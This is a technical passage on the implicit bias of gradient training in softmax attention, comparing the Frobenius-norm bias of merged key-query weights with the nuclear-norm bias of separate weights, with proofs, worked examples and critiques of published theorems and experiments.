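Is there any $W$ that meets the constraints? Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that there is for almost every dataset with $d \ge \max(T-1, n)$. With the fixed linear head $v$, the condition on the sequence length $T$ turns out to be unnecessary. If the queries are linearly independent, some vector $q$ satisfies $q^\top z_i = Y_i$ for every $i$, and the matrix $W = vq^\top$ then gives

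$$(x_{i,\mathrm{opt}_i} - x_{it})^\top v\, q^\top z_i = Y_i\, v^\top(x_{i,\mathrm{opt}_i} - x_{it}) = \gamma_{i,\mathrm{opt}_i} - \gamma_{it} > 0.$$

This matrix uses the output head as the key weights, so each token's attention score is its token value. Scaling the matrix up raises every gap to at least 1. The condition $n \le d$ is the serious restriction, since a model with $d = 1024$ trains on far more than 1024 queries. With more queries than dimensions, the constraints may still have a solution, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one.

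### Where the nuclear norm comes from

The step from $K$ and $Q$ to the nuclear norm rests on an identity. If $m$ is at least the rank of $W$, then

$$\min_{KQ^\top = W} \tfrac12\big(\|K\|_F^2 + \|Q\|_F^2\big) = \|W\|_*.$$

To prove it, take any factorization $W = KQ^\top$, and let $W = U\Sigma V^\top$ be the singular value decomposition with the zero singular values left out. Then

$$\|W\|_* = \mathrm{tr}(U^\top W V) = \mathrm{tr}\big((K^\top U)^\top (Q^\top V)\big) \le \|K^\top U\|_F\, \|Q^\top V\|_F \le \|K\|_F\,\|Q\|_F \le \tfrac12\big(\|K\|_F^2 + \|Q\|_F^2\big).$$

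The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The second holds because $U$ and $V$ have orthonormal columns, so multiplying by them can't raise a Frobenius norm. The third holds because a geometric mean is at most the arithmetic mean. Therefore, no factorization can give a value below $\|W\|_*$. The factorization $K = U\Sigma^{1/2}$, $Q = V\Sigma^{1/2}$ (with zeros in any spare columns) reaches this bound, since the squared norm of each factor is then the sum of the singular values.

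*Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning* (2024) gives a similar short proof. *Scalable Algorithms for Tractable Schatten Quasi-Norm Minimization* (2016) takes the identity from 2004 work by Srebro, Rennie and Jaakkola and states it for any inner dimension that is at least the rank of the matrix, so it can be used for narrow heads here.

The first section's example had $K = (1,-1)^\top$ and $Q = (2,0)^\top$, and their product had nuclear norm 2.83. Half the sum of their squared norms is $\tfrac12(2 + 4) = 3$. Multiplying $K$ by 10 and dividing $Q$ by 10 leaves the product unchanged but raises this half-sum to 100.02. Multiplying the original $K$ by $2^{1/4}$ and dividing the original $Q$ by the same factor makes both squared norms 2.83, so the half-sum falls to 2.83, the minimum for this product.

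The factorizations $W = KQ^\top$ that minimize $\|K\|_F^2 + \|Q\|_F^2$ are exactly the balanced ones, those with $K^\top K = Q^\top Q$. For balanced weights, $KK^\top = (WW^\top)^{1/2}$, so $\|K\|_F^2$ is the trace of that square root, which is $\|W\|_*$. The same holds for $Q$, so the sum equals its minimum, $2\|W\|_*$. If the weights are not balanced, some slight stretching of $K$'s columns, with the opposite stretching of $Q$'s, reduces the sum without changing the product.

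### Two queries, two answers

A case with $d = 2$ shows how the two norms pick different matrices. There are two sequences of two tokens each, with queries $e_1 = (1,0)$ and $e_2 = (0,1)$. The non-optimal token in each sequence is the zero vector, and the optimal tokens are

$$a_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad a_2 = (0.5,\,0.866),$$

two unit vectors 60° apart. (The head $v = (1,0)$ with both labels $+1$ makes them optimal.) Since $We_1$ is the first column $w_1$ of $W$ and $We_2$ is the second column $w_2$, the constraints are just $a_1^\top w_1 \ge 1$ and $a_2^\top w_2 \ge 1$.

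The squared Frobenius norm is $\|w_1\|^2 + \|w_2\|^2$, so each column can be chosen independently. The shortest vector whose inner product with a unit vector $a$ is 1 is $a$ itself, so the solution has columns $a_1$ and $a_2$.

Minimising the nuclear norm favours matrices whose columns share a direction. The vector $u = (1, 0.577)$ satisfies both $a_1^\top u = 1$ and $a_2^\top u = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, so we can use it for both columns. Its length is 1.155, which is longer than $a_1$ or $a_2$, so this choice does not minimise the Frobenius norm, but the resulting matrix has only one nonzero singular value.

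| | Frobenius solution | Nuclear solution |
|---|---|---|
| First column | (1, 0) | (1, 0.577) |
| Second column | (0.5, 0.866) | (1, 0.577) |
| Singular values | 1.225 and 0.707 | 1.633 and 0 |
| Rank | 2 | 1 |
| Frobenius norm | **1.414** | 1.633 |
| Nuclear norm | 1.932 | **1.633** |

To confirm that nothing beats these values, let $M$ be the matrix with columns $a_1$ and $a_2$, and write $\langle M, W\rangle$ for the sum of the products of matching entries. Every $W$ that meets the constraints satisfies

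$$\langle M, W\rangle = a_1^\top w_1 + a_2^\top w_2 \ge 2.$$

By Cauchy–Schwarz, $\langle M, W\rangle \le \|M\|_F\|W\|_F = 1.414\,\|W\|_F$, so $\|W\|_F \ge 1.414$. The nuclear norm has a matching inequality, $\langle M, W\rangle \le \|M\|\,\|W\|_*$, where $\|M\|$ is the largest singular value of $M$, also called its operator norm. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Success of the Nuclear Norm Heuristic* (2008) puts this as a duality between the two norms. The matrix $M^\top M$ has ones on its diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5, and $\|M\| = \sqrt{1.5} = 1.225$. Hence

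$$\|W\|_* \ge \frac{2}{1.225} = 1.633,$$

which the rank-one matrix attains. It is also the only matrix that does, because equality forces $W$ to use only the top pair of singular vectors of $M$, and $M$ has just one such pair.

The same numbers imply that each solution has the lower loss when the size limit is on its own norm. If the Frobenius norm can be at most 10, the Frobenius solution can reach a margin of $10/1.414 = 7.07$ and gives the wrong token 0.085% of the attention, while the nuclear solution reaches a margin of 6.12 and gives it 0.22%. If the nuclear norm can be at most 10 instead, the Frobenius solution reaches a margin of only 5.18 and gives the wrong token 0.56% of the attention, while the nuclear solution still gives it 0.22%.

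Written as separate key and query weights, the nuclear solution needs only one column in each factor, with $K = (1.107, 0.639)^\top$ and $Q = (0.904, 0.904)^\top$. The head compares tokens along a single direction and applies it equally to both queries. The Frobenius solution needs a second column in each factor, and its smallest possible sum of squared entries in $K$ and $Q$ is 18% larger. Both solutions pick the right token for both training queries but score tokens differently under other queries. Similarly, Vashisht and Ramaswamy's models could attend differently and still reach comparable predictive performance.

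How far apart the two solutions are depends on the data. If the angle between the unit vectors $a_1$ and $a_2$ is $\theta < 90°$, the same calculation puts the two solutions at an angle of $\theta/2$, treating matrices as long vectors. Here that is 30°, a correlation of 0.866. At $\theta = 0$ they coincide. At $\theta = 90°$ the nuclear problem has a whole family of solutions,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & b \\ b & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad -1 \le b \le 1,$$

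all with nuclear norm 2. The Frobenius solution, $b = 0$, is one of them, and the two at the ends have rank one. So minimizing the nuclear norm leans towards low rank without always insisting on it.

The difference disappears when all inputs share a single query $z$. Only the vector $Wz$ then matters, so the smallest $W$ under either norm has rank one, and the two norms agree on rank-one matrices. Tarzanagh and colleagues use this setting in the earlier paper, where they show that training a merged matrix with one fixed query is equivalent to training a single vector. That model suits a special classification token or a tunable prompt, but the effect of factorizing can't appear in its margin problem.

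### The regularization-path theorem

The regularization path makes the idea of a rising size limit precise. For merged weights, let $\bar W_R$ minimize $\mathcal{L}(W)$ subject to $\|W\|_F \le R$. For separate weights, let $(\bar K_R, \bar Q_R)$ minimize $\mathcal{L}(K,Q)$ subject to $\|K\|_F^2 + \|Q\|_F^2 \le 2R$. The theorem of Tarzanagh and colleagues assumes a smooth, strictly decreasing loss, a unique optimal token in each sequence, and constraints that have a solution. As $R \to \infty$,

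$$\frac{\bar W_R}{R} \to \frac{W^{\mathrm{mm}}}{\|W^{\mathrm{mm}}\|_F}, \qquad \mathrm{dist}\left(\frac{\bar K_R \bar Q_R^\top}{R},\ \frac{\mathcal{W}_\star^{\mathrm{mm}}}{C_\star}\right) \to 0.$$

Here $W^{\mathrm{mm}}$ is the solution of the Frobenius problem, $\mathcal{W}_\star^{\mathrm{mm}}$ is the set of solutions of the nuclear problem, and $C_\star$ is their nuclear norm. The second statement uses the distance to a set because the nuclear problem can have a family of solutions, like the one at 90°, and the path need not converge to a single member.

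The proof first eliminates $K$ and $Q$. By the factorization identity, the products that $K$ and $Q$ can form under the limit $\|K\|_F^2 + \|Q\|_F^2 \le 2R$ are exactly the matrices of rank at most $m$ with nuclear norm at most $R$. Both paths then consist of minimizers of $\mathcal{L}(W)$ under a norm limit, so one argument covers both.

Let $C$ be the smallest norm of any matrix that meets the constraints, so the best margin at size $R$ is $R/C$. The max-margin matrix, scaled to size $R$, leaks at most $Te^{-R/C}$ of the attention in any sequence, and its loss exceeds $\mathcal{L}_\star$ by at most a constant times that. Suppose the path did not converge to the max-margin directions. Then for some fixed $\delta > 0$ and arbitrarily large $R$, the minimizer would have a margin of at most $(1-\delta)R/C$. At least one sequence would leak at least about $e^{-(1-\delta)R/C}$, and the excess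 loss would be at least a constant times $\tfrac1n e^{-(1-\delta)R/C}$. For large $R$, the max-margin matrix has a smaller excess loss than this, which contradicts the choice of the minimizer.

The argument also gives a threshold,

$$\frac{R}{C} > \frac{1}{\delta}\log A,$$

beyond which the shortfall must be less than $\delta$. The constant $A$ grows with the number of sequences, their length, and the ratio between the largest and smallest differences in token value. With $A = 1000$, guaranteeing 99% of the best margin takes score gaps of about 690, at which the leaked attention is around $10^{-300}$. At a score gap of 10 the bound still allows a shortfall of 69%. The real path may straighten out much sooner, but the theorem is about the limit and promises little at moderate weights.

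The theorem describes global minimizers of a constrained problem, solved separately for each $R$, rather than the trajectory of gradient descent. The path therefore doesn't depend on a starting point or step size, and it converges even though gradient descent from $K = Q = 0$ never moves. Minimizers far along the path are balanced, since an unbalanced pair would use more of the norm limit than it needs. Gradient flow instead preserves any initial imbalance, though that imbalance matters less as the weights grow. Gradient descent may also converge to a max-margin direction for locally optimal tokens, which have higher values than their closest competing tokens in the margin problem but not the highest in their sequence.

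Tarzanagh and colleagues present the theorem as the first result to distinguish the "optimization dynamics" of the two versions. That overstates it, because the theorem does not describe how the weights change during training. They do list gradient descent on $K$ and $Q$ as an open problem. Sheen and colleagues, who later analysed gradient flow directly, say more cautiously that the path result "suggested" a nuclear-norm bias.

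### What the head dimension changes

The nuclear problem limits the rank of $W$ to $m$. If $m \ge d$, the limit has no effect and the problem is convex. For narrower heads the problem isn't convex, because the average of two rank-$m$ matrices can have rank greater than $m$.

The limit often doesn't matter, because the solutions have low rank anyway. Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that every solution of the Frobenius problem, and of the nuclear problem, has rank at most $n$, the number of training sequences. The reason is simple. Project each row of $W$ onto the span of the queries $z_1, \dots, z_n$. This leaves every $Wz_i$ and hence every score unchanged, and it strictly lowers both norms unless the rows were in the span already. A minimal $W$ therefore has all its rows there, and its rank can't exceed the number of linearly independent queries. In experiments with random data, the computed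 ranks respected the bound. (The discussion of those experiments gives it as $\max(n,d)$, which would be no restriction on a $d \times d$ matrix. The lemma's bound is $n$.)

A second lemma connects this to the head dimension. If the convex problem, which has no rank limit, has at least one solution of rank $m$ or less, then adding the limit doesn't change the minimum, and every solution of the limited problem also solves the convex one. If all the convex solutions have rank at most $m$, the two problems have exactly the same solutions. This is guaranteed when the number of sequences is at most the head dimension, $n \le m$. That condition isn't necessary, since in the two-query example $n = 2$ but the two problems already have the same solutions at $m = 1$.

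Tarzanagh and colleagues see this as a reason why heads with $m < d$ work well, particularly when data is limited. That qualification matters because a head with $m = 64$ meets the condition $n \le m$ only with at most 64 training queries, fewer than a single page of text supplies. For realistic data, one would have to solve the convex problem and check the rank of its solutions.

When the rank limit matters, the nuclear problem can have no solution. Let $d = 3$ and $v = (0,0,1)$, and let the queries $e_1$ and $e_2$ each occur once with label $Y = +1$ and once with $Y = -1$. Under $e_1$, let the optimal token minus each of its two rivals be $(1, 1, Y)$ and $(1, -1, Y)$. Under $e_2$, let the differences be $(1, 1, Y)$ and $(-1, 1, Y)$. The diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1 and 0 gives every optimal token a lead of exactly 1, so merged weights can solve the problem. With $m = 1$, the columns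 $We_1$ and $We_2$ are both multiples of one vector $k$. The constraints for $e_1$ then require $|k_1| > |k_2|$, but those for $e_2$ require $|k_2| > |k_1|$, so no solution exists.

The path theorem as stated assumes only that the Frobenius problem has a solution, which is true here. For narrow heads, the rank-limited problem must also have a solution, and the more general version in the paper's appendix assumes this. If the queries are linearly independent, this assumption holds automatically, because the matrix $vq^\top$ from earlier has rank one.

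### Does gradient descent follow the paths?

Tarzanagh and colleagues tested whether gradient descent leads to the same solutions as the regularization paths. Their smallest experiment has $n = d = m = 2$ and sequences of five tokens, with the queries drawn independently of the tokens. They trained one model with merged weights and one with separate weights and plotted how the vectors $Wz_1$ and $Wz_2$ moved. Both vectors turned towards the directions of the Frobenius solution under merged training and towards those of the nuclear solution under separate training.

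A larger experiment averages 100 random trials, with tokens, queries and output head drawn from the unit sphere. In both versions, the largest attention weight in each sequence approached 1, so the heads learned to select single tokens. Tarzanagh and colleagues then solved both margin problems for the tokens each run had selected, and tracked the correlation of the trained product with each solution. Merged weights reached a correlation of 1 with the Frobenius solution, and separate weights reached 1 with the nuclear solution. A high correlation short of 1 would be weak evidence of which solution training had found, since the two solutions in the two-query example correlate at 0.866. The comparison takes the selected tokens as given, so it tests the direction of $W$ but not whether training found the optimal tokens.

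Two details of the implementation weaken the result for separate weights. First, the runs used normalized gradient descent, which divides each gradient by its own length so that training doesn't stall as the loss flattens. With separate weights, it normalizes the gradients for $K$ and $Q$ independently, so the two matrices effectively have different step sizes, and the conservation law for $K^\top K - Q^\top Q$ no longer holds.

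The second is a tiny penalty, $\lambda(\|K\|_F^2 + \|Q\|_F^2)$ with $\lambda \approx 2.2 \times 10^{-16}$, which Tarzanagh and colleagues added to the loss for separate weights only. They added it because in long runs the norm of $KQ^\top$ kept rising even after the computed gradient had effectively reached zero. By the factorization identity, this is a nuclear-norm penalty on the product. It is negligible early on, but the gradient of the loss shrinks roughly like $e^{-\text{gap}}$ and becomes comparable to $\lambda$ at a score gap of about 36. Normalization then scales up the remaining gradient, including the penalty's contribution. Late in such a run, the penalty could therefore cause some of the preference for a small nuclear norm that is attributed to implicit bias.

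A further experiment varied the head dimension $m$ from 1 to 10 with $d = 20$ and compared the trained product with the nuclear solution for unlimited rank. The match improved as $m$ approached or passed $n$, which is consistent with the rank lemmas. For smaller $m$, the mismatch could mean that the head cannot represent that solution or that gradient descent missed the best solution of rank $m$, and the comparison does not distinguish between these explanations.

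## What has been proved about gradient training of separate weights?

In the experiments of the last section, gradient descent on $K$ and $Q$ ended at the nuclear solution. Proving that it must end there is harder than proving the corresponding result for merged weights, and existing proofs cover only special data and special starting points.

### The merged theorems

For merged weights, Tarzanagh and colleagues first prove that $\|W\|_F$ grows without bound from any starting matrix, for any fixed step size of at most $1/L_W$. The proof requires either that all non-optimal tokens in a sequence have equal value, or that the Frobenius solution scores every optimal token exactly 1 above each other token in its sequence. They expect the second condition to become common as $d$ grows.

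Weights can grow without approaching the direction of the Frobenius solution. A second theorem shows that they do converge to this direction under stronger conditions. Training starts at $W = 0$, and the first gradient step must be very long and already rank every optimal token first. Every later $W$ must also keep a margin of at least a fixed fraction of its norm. Because this last condition restricts the whole trajectory, the theorem assumes part of what one would like it to prove.

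The third theorem is a local result that applies to any choice of locally optimal tokens. As before, these tokens need only have higher values than their closest rivals in the margin problem. If $W$ starts large enough and close enough to the direction of that problem's solution, gradient descent converges to that direction, even when better tokens exist.

A single sequence shows how this can happen. Let the tokens be $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,1)$, with head $v = (1,5)$ and label $+1$, so their values are 0, 1 and 4. With one query, only the vector $p = Wz$ matters. If $p = (10, 0)$, the second token gets nearly all the attention, the first gets about $e^{-10}$, and the third, which is the best, gets only about $e^{-20}$. Each token's effect on the gradient depends on how much attention it receives, so the pull away from the first token is thousands of times stronger than the pull towards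 the third. Training makes $p$ longer in the same direction, and the third token loses even more attention.

Global convergence from an arbitrary start is therefore not guaranteed. Tarzanagh and colleagues conjecture that it holds for almost all datasets if every rival lies exactly on the margin and no other locally optimal direction exists. For each value of $d$, they tested 500 random problems with five sequences of five tokens. As $d$ grew, the share of runs that found all the optimal tokens approached 100% for both merged and separate weights. In *Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-Attention* (2024), Vasudeva, Deora and Thrampoulidis later proved global convergence under assumptions on the data, again for merged weights.

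### Diagonal key and query weights

Sheen and colleagues gave the first direct analysis of gradient flow on $K$ and $Q$. Their main theorem restricts both matrices to be diagonal, with entries $k_j$ and $q_j$, so that $W$ is diagonal too, with entries $\beta_j = k_jq_j$. The off-diagonal entries are frozen at zero, where unrestricted training would generally not leave them. The theorem states that $W$ converges to the direction of a diagonal matrix that has the smallest nuclear norm among all diagonal matrices meeting the margin constraints. It assumes the following:

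- The loss is exponential, training follows gradient flow, and $m \ge d$.
- Each sequence has a unique optimal token, and its other tokens all have the same value.
- Some diagonal matrix ranks every optimal token first. (The theorem doesn't list this condition, but the proof uses it.)
- The initial loss is no higher than it would be if one sequence gave its optimal token no attention and all the others gave theirs full attention.
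- At the start, $k_jq_j = 0$ for every $j$, but $k_j$ and $q_j$ are not both zero.
- The weights, divided by their margin, converge to a limit.

The proof begins with a change of variables. Write $g_j$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to $\beta_j$. Each coordinate follows the scalar equations $\dot k_j = -g_jq_j$ and $\dot q_j = -g_jk_j$. The sum and difference

$$w_{+,j} = \frac{k_j+q_j}{\sqrt2}, \qquad w_{-,j} = \frac{k_j-q_j}{\sqrt2}$$

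separate these equations and turn the product into a difference of squares:

$$\dot w_{+,j} = -g_j\,w_{+,j}, \qquad \dot w_{-,j} = g_j\,w_{-,j}, \qquad \beta_j = \tfrac12\big(w_{+,j}^2 - w_{-,j}^2\big).$$

Let $S_j(t) = -\int_0^t g_j\,d\tau$ be the accumulated pull on coordinate $j$. Then $w_{+,j}$ is its starting value times $e^{S_j}$, and $w_{-,j}$ is its starting value times $e^{-S_j}$. A zero product at the start makes the two starting values equal in size. If that size is $\omega_j$,

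$$\beta_j(t) = \omega_j^2\,\sinh\big(2S_j(t)\big), \qquad \sinh u = \tfrac12(e^u - e^{-u}).$$

For a merged diagonal matrix that starts at zero, $\beta_j = S_j$. Separate weights thus turn differences in accumulated pull into exponentially larger differences in weight.

At this initialization, one of $k_j$ and $q_j$ is zero and the other has size $\sqrt2\,\omega_j$. As in the scalar case earlier, this imbalance lets $\beta_j$ leave zero in either direction.

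The margin problem also simplifies. Multiply the query entry by entry with the difference between the optimal token and a rival, and call the result $B_{it}$. The score gap is then the inner product $\beta^\top B_{it}$. The nuclear norm of a diagonal matrix is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, written $\|\beta\|_1$, so the problem becomes

$$\min_\beta \|\beta\|_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \beta^\top B_{it} \ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i \text{ and } t \neq \mathrm{opt}_i.$$

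For a merged diagonal matrix, the ordinary length $\|\beta\|_2$ replaces $\|\beta\|_1$.

It remains to show that training solves this problem. With equal values among the non-optimal tokens, every rival pushes $\beta$ in the direction of its own $B_{it}$, so

$$2S_j = \sum_{i,t}\varphi_{it}\,B_{it,j},$$

where $\varphi_{it} \ge 0$ grows with the attention that the rival has received so far. Let $\mu$ be the margin of $\beta$, and suppose $\beta/\mu$ converges to $\hat\beta$. If $\hat\beta_j$ is positive, $\beta_j$ grows in proportion to $\mu$. Inverting the sinh then gives $2S_j = \log\mu$ plus a bounded term. Divide by $\log\mu$ and write $\lambda_{it} = \varphi_{it}/\log\mu$. In the limit,

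$$\sum_{i,t}\lambda_{it}B_{it,j} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat\beta_j > 0,\\ -1 & \text{if } \hat\beta_j < 0,\end{cases}$$

and the sum lies between $-1$ and 1 if $\hat\beta_j = 0$. This is the stationarity condition for the smallest $\|\beta\|_1$, with the $\lambda_{it}$ as multipliers.

The other conditions are that $\hat\beta$ meets the constraints and that any rival more than 1 behind has multiplier zero. The second holds because such a rival gets exponentially less attention than one on the margin, so its share of the accumulated pull vanishes. Because the problem is convex, these conditions are sufficient for a global solution. Merged weights satisfy $2\beta_j = \sum\varphi_{it}B_{it,j}$, with no logarithm, which leads to the stationarity condition for minimizing $\|\beta\|_2$.

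A case with one sequence makes the difference visible. Let the query be $(1,1)$, the optimal token $(1, 0.5)$ and its only rival the zero vector, so that $B = (1, 0.5)$. The smallest $\|\beta\|_2$ with $\beta^\top B \ge 1$ is at $\beta = (0.8, 0.4)$, and the smallest $\|\beta\|_1$ is at $(1, 0)$. Merged training from zero keeps $\beta_2/\beta_1$ at exactly 0.5. Under separate training, with the same $\omega$ in both coordinates, the ratio is $\sinh(S_1)/\sinh(2S_1)$, which tends to zero as the weights grow:

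| $\beta_2/\beta_1$ | Score gap 1 | Score gap 10 | Score gap 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Separate, $\omega = 1$ | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Separate, $\omega = 0.1$ | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.007 |

The starting scale $\omega$ doesn't affect the limit, but it strongly affects how close training gets to it. At a score gap of 10, the optimal token already has 99.995% of the attention, but weights that started from $\omega = 1$ are still far from the solution in the theorem.

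### How restrictive the diagonal theorem is

Equal values for non-optimal tokens is the mildest of the special assumptions, since Sheen and colleagues say that the proof tolerates small differences. The bound on the initial loss can be severe. Suppose all sequences have $T$ tokens and the same two token values, which differ by $\Delta$. At $\beta = 0$ every token gets $1/T$ of the attention, and the bound becomes

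$$e^{-\Delta/T} \le \frac{1 + (n-1)e^{-\Delta}}{n}.$$

$\Delta$ has to be at least roughly $T\log n$, which is about 46 for 100 sequences of ten tokens. Multiplying the fixed head $v$ by a large constant can satisfy this bound, but most heads would not satisfy it without this scaling. The proof needs the bound because a vanishing gradient implies only that each optimal token ends with either all of the attention or none of it. The low initial loss rules out the second outcome.

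Restricting the matrices to be diagonal also changes which problem training solves. In the one-sequence example, the two norms pick different diagonal matrices, but they would pick the same full matrix because there is only one query. In the two-query example of the previous section, the norms pick different full matrices, but both pick the diagonal matrix $(1, 1.155)$, because the constraints on diagonal matrices are just $\beta_1 \ge 1$ and $0.866\,\beta_2 \ge 1$. For some data, no diagonal matrix scores the optimal token above its rival. If the query is $(1,0)$, the optimal token is $(0,1)$ and its rival is zero, every diagonal $W$ gives both tokens a score of 0.

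### The theorem for general weights

For full matrices with $m \ge d$, Sheen and colleagues keep the assumptions about token values, initial loss and the limit, and add conditions on the data. The symbol $a_i$ denotes the optimal token of sequence $i$.

- The optimal tokens of different sequences are orthogonal, and so are their queries.
- Each query is parallel to its optimal token, in the same or the opposite direction.
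- The non-optimal tokens in each sequence come in pairs $x, x'$ with $a_i^\top x = a_i^\top x'$ and $x + x' = 2c\,a_i$ for some $c$ between $-1$ and 1, with 1 itself excluded.

The initial weights must fit the data too. They have the form $K = U_K\Lambda_KV^\top$ and $Q = U_Q\Lambda_QV^\top$, where $\Lambda_K$ and $\Lambda_Q$ are diagonal and $V$ is orthogonal. The columns of $U_K$ include the directions of all the optimal tokens, and the matching columns of $U_Q$ are the directions of their queries. The entries of $\Lambda_K$ and $\Lambda_Q$ satisfy the earlier condition of zero products and nonzero factors. By the theorem, all these assumptions together imply that $W$ converges in direction to a solution of the nuclear problem.

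The proof depends on the pairing. With such weights, the two tokens of a pair have equal attention scores, so they get equal attention, and the parts of their pulls that point away from $a_i$ cancel. The gradient is then a sum of matrices $a_iz_i^\top$ with negative coefficients. These matrices have the same singular vectors as $KQ^\top$, so training changes only the singular values, and the diagonal argument applies to those values.

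Randomly initialized weights would almost never have this form. Constructing them requires already knowing the optimal tokens, which training is supposed to find. Orthogonality also limits the number of sequences to $d$, and no two sequences can share a query.

### On these data the two norms agree

The theorem has a further limit, which Sheen and colleagues do not mention. Take any $W$ that meets the margin constraints, and average the constraints for a pair $x, x'$:

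$$\tfrac12\big[(a_i - x) + (a_i - x')\big]^\top Wz_i = (1-c)\,a_i^\top Wz_i \ge 1.$$

The pair with the largest $c$ gives the strongest requirement. Call that value $c_i$, and let $u_i$ and $v_i$ be the unit vectors along $a_i$ and $z_i$. Then every $W$ that meets the constraints satisfies

$$u_i^\top Wv_i \ge b_i, \qquad b_i = \frac{1}{(1-c_i)\,\|a_i\|\,\|z_i\|}.$$

Now consider the matrix $W_0 = \sum_i b_i\,u_iv_i^\top$. It meets the constraints, because the pairing conditions give $a_i^\top x = c\,\|a_i\|^2$ and hence

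$$(a_i - x)^\top W_0z_i = \frac{1-c}{1-c_i} \ge 1.$$

Since the $u_i$ are orthonormal and the $v_i$ are too, the singular values of $W_0$ are the $b_i$. For any other $W$ that meets the constraints,

$$\|W\|_F^2 \ge \sum_i (u_i^\top Wv_i)^2 \ge \sum_i b_i^2 = \|W_0\|_F^2,$$

$$\|W\|_* \ge \Big\langle \sum_i u_iv_i^\top,\; W\Big\rangle = \sum_i u_i^\top Wv_i \ge \sum_i b_i = \|W_0\|_*.$$

The second line uses the duality from the previous section and the fact that $\sum_i u_iv_i^\top$ has operator norm 1. So $W_0$ solves both margin problems.

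For a numerical check, let $d = 3$ and $v = (1,1,0)$, with both labels $+1$. The first sequence has query and optimal token $(1,0,0)$ and other tokens $(0.5, 0, \pm1)$. The second has query and optimal token $(0,1,0)$ and other tokens $(0,0,\pm1)$. Averaging the two constraints from each sequence gives $W_{11} \ge 2$ and $W_{22} \ge 1$. Among the matrices that satisfy the constraints, $\mathrm{diag}(2,1,0)$ has both the smallest Frobenius norm, $\sqrt5$, and the smallest nuclear norm, 3.

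The trajectories end in the same place as well. From the aligned start, or from $W = 0$ with merged weights, gradient flow keeps $W = \sum_i\beta_i\,u_iv_i^\top$, and the smallest score gap in sequence $i$ is $\beta_i/b_i$. Up to bounded factors, for large $\beta_i$,

$$\dot\beta_i \approx e^{-\beta_i/b_i} \ \text{ (merged)}, \qquad \dot\beta_i \approx \beta_i\,e^{-\beta_i/b_i} \ \text{ (separate)}.$$

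In both cases $\beta_i/b_i$ grows like $\log t$, with only lower-order corrections, so $W$ approaches the direction of $W_0$. This calculation proves that the limit exists and that the loss reaches its lower limit, so the general theorem didn't need to assume a limit or a low initial loss. But merged and separate weights converge to the same direction on these data. Of the two theorems, only the diagonal one distinguishes the Frobenius bias from the nuclear bias.

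### A full-matrix case where they differ

The method behind the theorem can show a difference if the optimal tokens are not orthogonal. In the two-query example, the optimal tokens $a_1$ and $a_2$ are unit vectors 60° apart. If the head is changed to $v = (1.5, 0.866)$, both tokens have value 1.5. As long as the two score gaps are equal, both sequences contribute equally to the gradient, which is $G = -hM$, where $h$ is a positive number that changes over time and $M$ is the fixed matrix with columns $a_1$ and $a_2$.

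Merged weights starting from zero stay on the line through $M$, which is the Frobenius solution. Separate weights follow $\dot K = hMQ$ and $\dot Q = hM^\top K$. Start them along the singular vectors of $M$, with zero products and factors of scale $\omega$ as before. Both score gaps then stay equal, and the singular values of $KQ^\top$ are

$$\beta_j = \omega^2\sinh(2\sigma_jH), \qquad H = \int_0^t h\,d\tau, \qquad \sigma_1 = 1.225,\ \ \sigma_2 = 0.707.$$

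As $H$ grows, the ratio of the first singular value to the second grows without bound, and the direction converges to the rank-one nuclear solution. With $\omega = 0.1$ and a score gap of 10, the second singular value is 3% of the first, while under merged training it stays at 58%.

The starting point matters here, however. If $K$ and $Q$ both start with nothing along the first pair of singular vectors, they never gain anything there. The product then grows in the direction of

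$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1.732 & 1.732 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix has margin 1, and the loss still approaches its lower limit, but its nuclear norm is 2.83, while the minimum is 1.63. Gradient flow on separate weights therefore does not minimize the nuclear norm from every starting point, even when it selects all the right tokens. Tarzanagh and colleagues had warned that training might converge to a stationary point of the margin problem in $K$ and $Q$ that is not the best one.

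In this example the bad direction is unstable. Any small component along the first pair eventually outgrows the component along the second, so training from a random start should escape. A general proof would have to show that this also happens for data without this symmetry, where the singular vectors of the gradient rotate during training.

### Work since 2024

The closest later result starts from small random weights, so it needs no alignment. In *From Condensation to Rank Collapse*, Chen and Luo (2025) study a one-layer transformer that trains separate key and query weights along with its value and feed-forward weights. They assume that the value and feed-forward weights settle first, while $K$ and $Q$ are still tiny. The gradient $G$ is then nearly constant, and $\dot K = -GQ$, $\dot Q = -G^\top K$ is a linear system. If $G$ has a unique largest singular value, $K$ and $Q$, each divided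 by its norm, converge to rank-one matrices.

That is a low-rank bias from a generic start, but only while the linear system describes training. If the two largest singular values of $G$ are 1 and 0.9, the ratio of the leading part of $K$ to the next takes about 23 units of time to grow tenfold, and the leading part itself grows by a factor of $10^{10}$ in that time. Unless the weights start extremely small, the softmax will have changed $G$ long before then. The theorem doesn't cover the margin or the direction in which the weights finally diverge. Chen and Luo saw a sharp drop in the rank of the key and query weights in a two-layer model of Wikipedia text, so the effect isn't confined to the linear system.

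*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient flow converges in direction, without assuming that a limiting direction exists, for other networks whose output grows roughly like a fixed power of the size of their weights. The paper's conditions imply that an exponential loss falls to zero. Attention with a fixed head can't meet these conditions, because its loss always stays above the positive limit $\mathcal{L}_\star$.

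New theorems about attention itself still tend to use merged weights. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) extends the max-margin result to squared loss for a single key-query matrix, though it still needs some technical assumptions. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026) treats a layer with very many heads, each with merged key and query weights, and proves that if training converges, it reaches a global minimum.

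Less has been proved for Adam. In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) prove that a version of Adam favours a large margin relative to the largest single weight, a different bias from gradient descent's. Their result requires networks whose output scales exactly as a power of the weights, which excludes softmax attention. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) has related results for linear models and leaves self-attention to future work.

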